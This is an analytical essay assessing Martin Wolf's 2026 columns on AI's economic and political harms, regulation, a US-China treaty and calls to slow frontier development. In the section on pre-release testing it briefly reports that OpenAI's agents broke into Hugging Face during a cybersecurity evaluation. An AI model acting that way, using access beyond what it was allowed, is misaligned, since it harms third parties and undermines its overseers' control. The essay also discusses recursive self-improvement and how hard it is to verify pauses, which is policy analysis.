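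A week later, Wolf examined AI's harms in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, published in The Irish Times. He first answered people who had told him that he had no right to comment because he was not an expert, saying that a democracy is "a shared political project" in which everyone may debate how to manage dangerous technologies, as was true of the atomic bomb. He added that, after the harm done by social media, technology bosses had lost any claim to decide alone.

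This is right about factual questions, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, where a columnist's opinion is worth little beside a laboratory test. But how much risk of that kind a society should accept in return for faster growth depends on what people value, and knowing how to train a model does not help anyone decide that. Wolf's columns are mostly about questions of value, though his confidence that AI is "definitely dangerous" depends on the answers to factual ones.

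Wolf sorted the harms into three rough groups: a collapse in fundamental human values, some huge specific dangers, and widespread disruption. Under values, he asked whether people would still struggle to understand things once machines did the thinking, or would be spoon-fed. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho suggests how this could happen. Most forecasts compare AI with a fixed human standard, but people who expect to lose to a machine may put less effort into learning, and would have fewer skilled people to learn from. Human ability would then fall as machine ability rose, so machines would overtake people sooner than forecast.

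Wolf cares most about accountability. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, had announced the creation of "the non-human corporation", and on 4 June the FT published his case for it under the headline *Argentina invites AI to free itself*. Companies are already legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Wolf objected that an AI company might make decisions without any people in it. A chief executive who commits a crime can go to prison, but there is no equivalent punishment for a program. He asked whether an AI suffers, bleeds or can bear moral responsibility, and answered no. He also asked who would answer for war crimes if AI directed armies of robots.

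Wolf mixed two arguments here, and one is much better than the other. The weaker one is that an AI cannot be a legal person because it does not bleed or suffer. Ordinary companies do not bleed or suffer either, yet the law treats them as persons, and anyone who relied on this argument would have to reconsider if an AI ever turned out to have feelings. The better argument is that the law can tolerate artificial persons because it can deter the human beings behind them, who fear prison and disgrace. Milei's supporters could reply that an AI company might hold assets or insurance and pay for the damage it did. That would compensate some victims, but if nobody can lose more than the company's money, the penalty will not deter a crime that is still profitable after paying it.

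Wolf spent less time on the specific dangers. Anthropic had warned about the possible effects of its model Mythos on cyber security, and he thought that an AI able to disrupt the computer systems on which everything depends would make life radically insecure and allow limitless extortion. He found the possibility of designing lethal pathogens terrifying. He said little about the third group of dangers, disruption, until the following week, when he wrote about jobs.

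### The evidence on jobs

Wolf began his 17 June column, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, with reasons to doubt that mass unemployment was close. The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) had estimated in 2025 that one worker in four was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3% of world employment was in the most exposed category. Wolf thought this did not look like a huge disruption.

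The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so 3.3% is still about 115 million people, though not all of them would lose their jobs. Wolf had worried since 2023 that graduates in rich countries would lose income and status. A world average is also a poor guide to that danger, because it includes hundreds of millions of farmers, builders and street traders whose work language models barely affect.

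His second piece of evidence, from the FT's data columnist John Burn-Murdoch, was that AI had produced a surge in the supply of apps without a matching rise in their use. Output had also risen more in the early stages of software development than in finished products. A firm that writes code ten times faster still has to test it, fix it and find customers, and those steps now limit how much it can sell. This is much the same as Frey's verification tax. But the measure misses software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store and may account for much of the benefit.

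Wolf contrasted this with the view of Vinod Khosla, a technology investor and early backer of OpenAI. Khosla was certain that AI would do 80% of the economically valuable work in 80% of all jobs, and sooner than most people believe. He expected mass underemployment by the next decade. If all jobs were of equal value, AI would be doing 64% of today's work and people 36%. Output would then have to grow to about 2.8 times its present level to keep everyone as busy as they are now. Economies have grown by much more than that, but over generations. Whether mass underemployment follows therefore depends almost entirely on how soon AI takes over this work, and Wolf quoted Khosla's certainty about the timing but no evidence for it.

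Survey results so far are closer to the ILO's view than to Khosla's. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues questioned expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Young workers show more signs of trouble. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, studied American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by more than a tenth relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had not suffered the same decline. AI may not explain all of this, because technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates had risen. But firms that wanted to use AI without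 dismissing anyone would begin by hiring fewer beginners, so the early stage of automation would probably look like this.

Wolf accepted that scepticism about speed and scale was justified, but agreed with Khosla on the need to prepare, arguing that "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency." That is reasonable as long as the burden of preparing is small compared with the harm of being unprepared. But the right preparations depend on the outcome. A gradual decline in openings for new graduates calls for training and help in finding a first job, while the end of most paid work would call for a different way of distributing income.

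### From lost jobs to autocracy

Wolf ended the third column with his largest claim, that there was a good chance AI would eventually devastate the labour market and increase inequality. Economic power, and then political power, would become concentrated in a tiny number of businesses and people, creating "an enormous risk of an autocratic overthrow of democracy". He added that this was already happening.

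Even if AI replaces many workers, its owners will keep most of the gain only if rivals cannot catch up. If many companies sell equally good AI, competition forces prices down and most of the gain goes to customers. Carvalho states explicitly that his account of concentration holds if advanced AI continues to need enormous capital and secret knowledge. In that case, a few companies in Silicon Valley and China would control much of the world's supply of thinking, which every other industry would have to buy. Munchau, however, judges that the leading Chinese developers are not far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Wolf himself took DeepSeek's success in 2025 as proof that nobody would monopolise the technology, and he did not say what had changed since then.

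AI has nevertheless created great fortunes well before any mass unemployment. The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) put Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang's stake in the company at $175bn, 50 times its value seven years earlier. Such fortunes depend largely on what investors expect AI companies to earn, so a burst bubble would destroy much of this wealth. But it might not spread power more widely, because the largest technology companies have enough cash to survive and buy weaker rivals.

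Wolf has long written about how wealth becomes political power. In a 2014 column on robots, which *Martin Wolf Sounds Cautionary Note on Rise of Robots* (Yves, 2014) quoted at length, he wrote that the wealthy "become indifferent to the fate of the rest", and that a vast inequality of power follows. Carvalho explains this indifference by starting from the same need for workers and soldiers that, in Wolf's book, led elites to share power. Industrial countries built welfare states to stave off revolution. He argues that once machines can produce goods and win wars, a country's strength no longer depends on its population, and its elites gain nothing from paying for schools or a basic income. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and it requires capable robots as well as clever software. The argument is more frightening than the usual one about campaign donations because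 it would apply even in a country that banned them.

The US elections of November 2026 tested the more ordinary version, in which money buys political influence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well. Voters also supported limits on data centres. Share prices fell two days later, and Reuters reported that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2tn in value in a day, partly because investors feared what the winners might do. That fear suggests investors did not think the industry already controlled the government.

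One election is limited evidence. Transformer also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, so the industry's candidates may have lost because Democrats did well generally. Money usually achieves more in lobbying over technical rules that few voters follow than in a public fight about electricity bills. Munchau doubts that the Democrats will turn against the industry, arguing that Bill Clinton made them the party of financial capitalism and that no American government can ignore China. Even so, the elections are a reason to think that this step in Wolf's argument is weaker than he made it sound, at least while people still have jobs and the bargaining power that goes with them.

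The final step, from concentrated power to autocracy, has the least support. Wolf gave no example of what was "already happening". If he meant the decline of American democracy, he had attributed that in his own book to stagnant incomes, the financial crisis and Donald Trump, all of which predate ChatGPT. By June 2026, AI had affected the labour market too little to have caused that decline through job losses.

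He has also described two ways autocracy could arise without distinguishing them. In 2023 he feared that angry graduates would use their votes against the system, and in 2026 that a handful of owners would become so powerful that votes would hardly matter. The two dangers could combine if a rich man financed a demagogue who exploited the graduates' anger, but a government trying to prevent either would need to know which was nearer. The November results suggest that voters still have plenty of power, so the first looks nearer for now.

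### Sharing the gains

As a remedy, Wolf wrote that "a good part of the increased income and wealth must be shared". He did not say how large a part, through which taxes, or whether people should receive cash, public services or shares in the companies. He was more specific in 2014, when he proposed a basic income, which he has since rejected, and a public stake in the income from patents.

Others were proposing specific policies that same month. Khosla's forecast came from an article calling for a new tax code. President Trump had proposed an AI fund, which the FT's own editorial of 10 June called good politics but bad economics, and some AI laboratories seemed to favour a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of state-owned investments held for citizens. These schemes would have different effects on the chain that Wolf fears. A tax that pays for benefits raises people's incomes but leaves control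 of the companies with their owners. A public fund would give citizens part of the ownership, but a government that depended on AI companies' profits would have a reason not to regulate those companies. Carvalho puts more weight on competition policy, which would stop the concentration from forming.

Wolf warned that if people did not act now "it will be far too late". He did not explain the urgency, but it follows from Carvalho's argument. If elites agree to share only while they need workers, workers have to secure that agreement before machines can replace them, and before anyone can be sure that this will happen. It is hard to persuade voters of this when executives expect to lose less than 1 per cent of jobs.

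The profits would also be hard to share across borders, because most would arise in the United States and perhaps China, while the lost jobs could be anywhere. The American government could tax the profits to compensate an American lawyer who lost work, but a British or Indian government would have to tax companies whose owners, data centres and legal homes are mostly abroad.

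## June to September 2026: regulation, a treaty and a slower pace

Wolf wanted limits on AI itself to guard against dangers such as an engineered pathogen or a machine that nobody controls, since sharing the gains from AI would not protect anyone from these. But he began June doubting that humanity could impose any limits. On 3 June he called AI "existential" because it might change almost everything. He thought humanity would "pause the whole thing" if it had any collective sense and were able to stop itself, but he believed it had neither the sense nor the ability. He had also written in 2023 that "We will not halt this revolution either", but now he added that halting it would be sensible.

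He reached this view without forecasting AI's progress. Demis Hassabis thinks the world is on the threshold of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Wolf said he had no idea whether that was true. Such uncertainty supports caution if the harm would be irreversible, but it is a weaker reason to pause at any particular moment. If human-level AI is thirty years away, a pause in 2026 would delay useful products and might collapse long before anyone needed it.

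### Two races and a treaty

A week later, in a column that The Irish Times carried, Wolf cited an explanation by Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, of why nobody stops. Ferguson sees two arms races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. Washington has chosen not to regulate the race among its companies, a choice Ferguson attributes largely to the race with China. He concludes that the US cannot control its companies' "mafia-like" competition without a US-China agreement on regulation. Wolf therefore proposed "some sort of AI disarmament treaty" between the two countries to contain the biggest dangers.

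Ferguson's argument implies that controlling the companies requires an agreement with China, but an agreement may not be enough. An American government might also leave the companies alone because it dislikes regulation, wants growth before an election or listens to their lobbyists. If those are the real reasons, a treaty would not persuade it to regulate them.

A treaty also has to make complying worth more to each government than cheating. Suppose a government values shared restraint at 5, a secret lead over a rival that complies at 10, and getting caught, after which the race resumes, at 2. If inspectors catch cheats with probability *p*, cheating is worth 10 − 8*p* on average, which is more than 5 whenever *p* is below about 63%. If the secret lead is worth 20, inspectors have to catch more than 83% of cheats to make complying the better choice. These numbers are only illustrative, but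 they show a difficulty with Wolf's proposal. Governments that expect AI to become more powerful have a greater need for a treaty, but also more to gain by breaking it.

Wolf did not discuss inspection, and he opened the same column by predicting that regulation would "in all probability" fail. The only good news he offered was that people were becoming frightened, which might make rules possible. Trying something that will probably fail makes sense if trying has few drawbacks and success would be very valuable.

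### Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI

Near the start of his 17 June column in the Financial Times, Wolf quoted Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It appeared on 4 June, the day after Wolf's remark about pausing, and Axios covered it the same day in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Favaro and Clark described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, and they did not think it was inevitable, but they thought it could come before most institutions were ready.

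Their evidence came largely from inside Anthropic. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark admitted that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI.

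People still chose which problems to work on. To test whether Claude could make some of those choices, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. In April 2026 its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. But this sample included only human mistakes, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

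The work that people still do limits the speed of the whole process, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster. Anthropic had already met this limit, because its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Full recursive self-improvement would remove the limit, and progress would then depend on the supply of computing power.

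Wolf inferred that if even Anthropic was afraid, everyone else had more reason to be. He quoted its view that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" but not its next sentence, which warned that a slowdown might make everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. He made a similar point later in the column.

The phrase "if even Anthropic" implies that the company was speaking against its own interest, which is doubtful. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market flotation the week before. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had previously accused the company of using safety rules to hold back its rivals, a charge it rejects. Warning that its product may soon build its own successor also advertises the product. Anthropic's measurements, which outside evaluators could check, deserve more weight than its fears.

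### Liability, testing and a global agreement

In his 17 June column, Wolf called for people to remain accountable for what AI does, with criminal and civil penalties for owners, managers and officials when it causes damage. He also wanted developers to test new AI software before releasing it, as drug companies must test medicines. Because companies compete across borders, he wanted a global agreement on testing, control and liability, ideally centred on the US and China.

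Wolf did not say whether owners and managers would face punishment for any damage or only for damage they should have prevented. If the law punished all damage, a careful manager could go to prison for an accident that nobody could have foreseen. If it punished only carelessness, prosecutors would have to show what a competent developer should have known. That would be difficult because, as Olson (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei admits that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Many legal systems make firms pay for harm from dangerous activities whether or not they were careless, and reserve prison for recklessness. A similar rule would fit Wolf's purpose. But liability could not replace testing, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate the victims of a pandemic.

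Testing before release also has a gap, because a model can help build its successor inside the laboratory without ever being released. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the evaluation group METR. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI later described a two-week pause in training and tighter security. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not have prevented the break-in. Wolf applied his comparison with medicines only to release, but extending it to earlier stages could close this gap, because drug companies also need permission to try a new compound on people, long before they may sell it.

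Wolf thought that, until the US and China could agree, the European Union might not be a bad regulator of last resort, because people around the world trust it more than either country. The EU can set conditions for selling AI to Europeans, but it has much less influence over models that a company trains in California or Hangzhou and uses only internally.

### Nuclear weapons and medicines as precedents

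On 3 June Wolf had written that the fairly successful controls on nuclear weapons and new drugs "cannot be precedents" for AI. Only states have so far owned nuclear weapons, while companies own AI, and drugs are a single class of products, while AI has countless uses. Yet the following week he compared AI with nuclear weapons and proposed a disarmament treaty, and a week after that he used drug testing as his model. He did not say that he had changed his mind or explain how these proposals fitted his earlier argument.

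Part of the conflict can be resolved. On 10 June Wolf compared AI with nuclear weapons because both could do great harm, and equally dangerous things can need different methods of control. But the term "disarmament treaty" also implies controlling AI in the same way as nuclear weapons.

Restricting the treaty to the worst dangers answers his objection about drugs fairly well. Nobody can test a general-purpose technology for all its effects, but a laboratory can test whether a model gives an amateur useful help in making a pathogen, which is about as definite a question as whether a pill lowers blood pressure.

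His objection about ownership was always weaker than he thought. Private companies run nuclear power stations in several countries, and international inspectors still check their uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Wolf did not mention, is a closer precedent. It covers substances with many peaceful uses, and its inspectors visit commercial factories. The objection is stronger when a developer lets anyone download a model, because inspectors cannot visit every computer that holds a copy.

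Recursive self-improvement does not fit into a narrow treaty. It is a way of making AI, so governments could restrict it only by watching how laboratories train their models, which is close to the general pause that Wolf had called impossible. Anthropic said such a pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, and someone to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification can work, but added that such systems took decades to build. A narrow treaty therefore resolves Wolf's contradiction for pathogens and some weapons, but not for recursive self-improvement, the danger that worried him on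 17 June.

### The September calls for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that the three executives also wanted stronger safeguards and oversight backed by governments. Anthropic committed to independent evaluators.

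Wolf sided with them. The Irish Times published his column on 21 September as *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026). According to its summary, slowing innovation would be hard, "both practically and politically", but was the right decision. Anyone who waits for proof that AI is catastrophic will get it only after the catastrophe, and the headline resembles Wolf's warning in June that it would be "far too late" if people did not act.

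This was a smaller demand than the pause he had imagined in June, when he pointed out that Anthropic might want to slow down but could not control its competitors. Now the heads of two of those competitors said they wanted to slow down too. If they meant it, several of the companies would be glad to have a government stop the race. But executives can call for a slowdown without acting on it. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and announced his own AI company that July.

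The race between the countries had changed less. Trump attributed the concern to "very negative forces" that were exaggerating the danger, and a treaty would need his signature. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI developers use, told a San Francisco conference that developers should "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Folha de S.Paulo's *Os dez dias que fizeram soar o alerta sobre IA* (2026), a Reuters report on the ten days of alarm, noted that investors were still putting billions into the industry.

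### The case against slowing down

Some critics distrusted the people calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspected a commercial motive, since spending billions to build the biggest model may not be a good sales pitch. Olson thought Amodei's warning did not go far enough. These objections don't count much against Wolf, who had written in June that society could not rely on the self-restraint of AI's creators. They do matter for the design of a slowdown, because a uniform speed limit would preserve the current ranking and so benefit the leader most.

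James Pethokoukis, an American writer who favours faster technological progress, made a broader case in May, though not in reply to Wolf. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the politics of AI but had not made government approval of new models a good idea. Sacks similarly accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn answered that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

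In July, Pethokoukis's *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026) attacked *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. He objected mainly to its economics. In the scenario, output grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. He was certain that the public would revolt long before that. This is a good criticism of the scenario but hardly an argument against a treaty, because voters who would revolt against such rapid change might well support an agreement to slow it.

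His point about China is more of a problem for Wolf. New York had just imposed a one-year moratorium on very large data centres, which Pethokoukis thought would delight Chinese AI firms. He judged Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be roughly as good as the model that was Anthropic's flagship until the month before. If its lead is that short, America could soon lose it by slowing down alone. But near-equality should also make a joint agreement easier, because neither country would have to give up a large advantage.

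Nobody in this debate has convincingly estimated the cost of delay. If Goldman's forecast of an extra 1.5 points of growth a year is right, delaying the whole decade of gains by a year would leave output about 1.5% lower in each of ten years, or roughly 15% of one year's output in total. Slowing only the development of frontier models would cost less, because businesses could keep learning to use the models they already have. Most of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had not yet seen any gain from those models. Medicine is a harder case because, if AI can speed up medical research as much as Amodei has predicted, a delay would mean that some patients die before new treatments arrive. Wolf would have to weigh those deaths against the lives a slowdown might save.

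Time to adjust is also valuable. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told Pethokoukis that Anthropic expected recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. Mallaby himself would probably prefer it to be ten years away, so that society could absorb the change. Pethokoukis recalled David Autor saying that slower exposure to the surge of Chinese imports might have given workers more time. But Mallaby doubted that any one laboratory could slow progress much, because so many others would carry on if Hassabis closed Google DeepMind tomorrow.

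By August Pethokoukis was less sure that a slowdown was politically impossible. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) repeated his reasons for doubt, including competition with China, political polarisation and the Trump administration's inability to manage a major governance effort. But more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". He wondered whether forecasters already expected a slowdown, which might explain why they kept pushing back their predicted dates for human-level AI despite rapid progress.

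### Governments and laboratories since June

The US government soon complicated Wolf's forecast that regulation would fail. On 12 June, two days after he published it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. An executive order that month also set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims a licensing requirement. Wolf's 17 June column asked for something similar but did not mention the withdrawal.

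The US government did this without any agreement with China, so Ferguson's claim that a US-China deal has to come first is too strong, at least for controls on release. American officials were willing to hold back a leading company when they saw a threat to national security.

The American system for testing AI is still less open than drug regulation, where regulators publish their standards and the reasons for their decisions. According to *AI #172*, a newsletter issue from June, the US government told CAISI, its AI testing centre, to stop publishing evaluations. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or benefited from its maker's connections in the White House, so the system lacks the accountability that Wolf wanted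 alongside testing.

International action has followed his forecast more closely. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Six months is too short to judge whether a treaty is possible, but the US and China, which Wolf called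 the keystones, have not begun work on one.

The September calls had not slowed Anthropic by the time METR examined it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Some of the work behind that estimate must predate Amodei's essay, so the estimate does not show that he was insincere. The faster pace does make Wolf's treaty more urgent and harder to write. If it continued, models would improve about as much during five years of negotiations over limits as they would have in ten years at the earlier rate.
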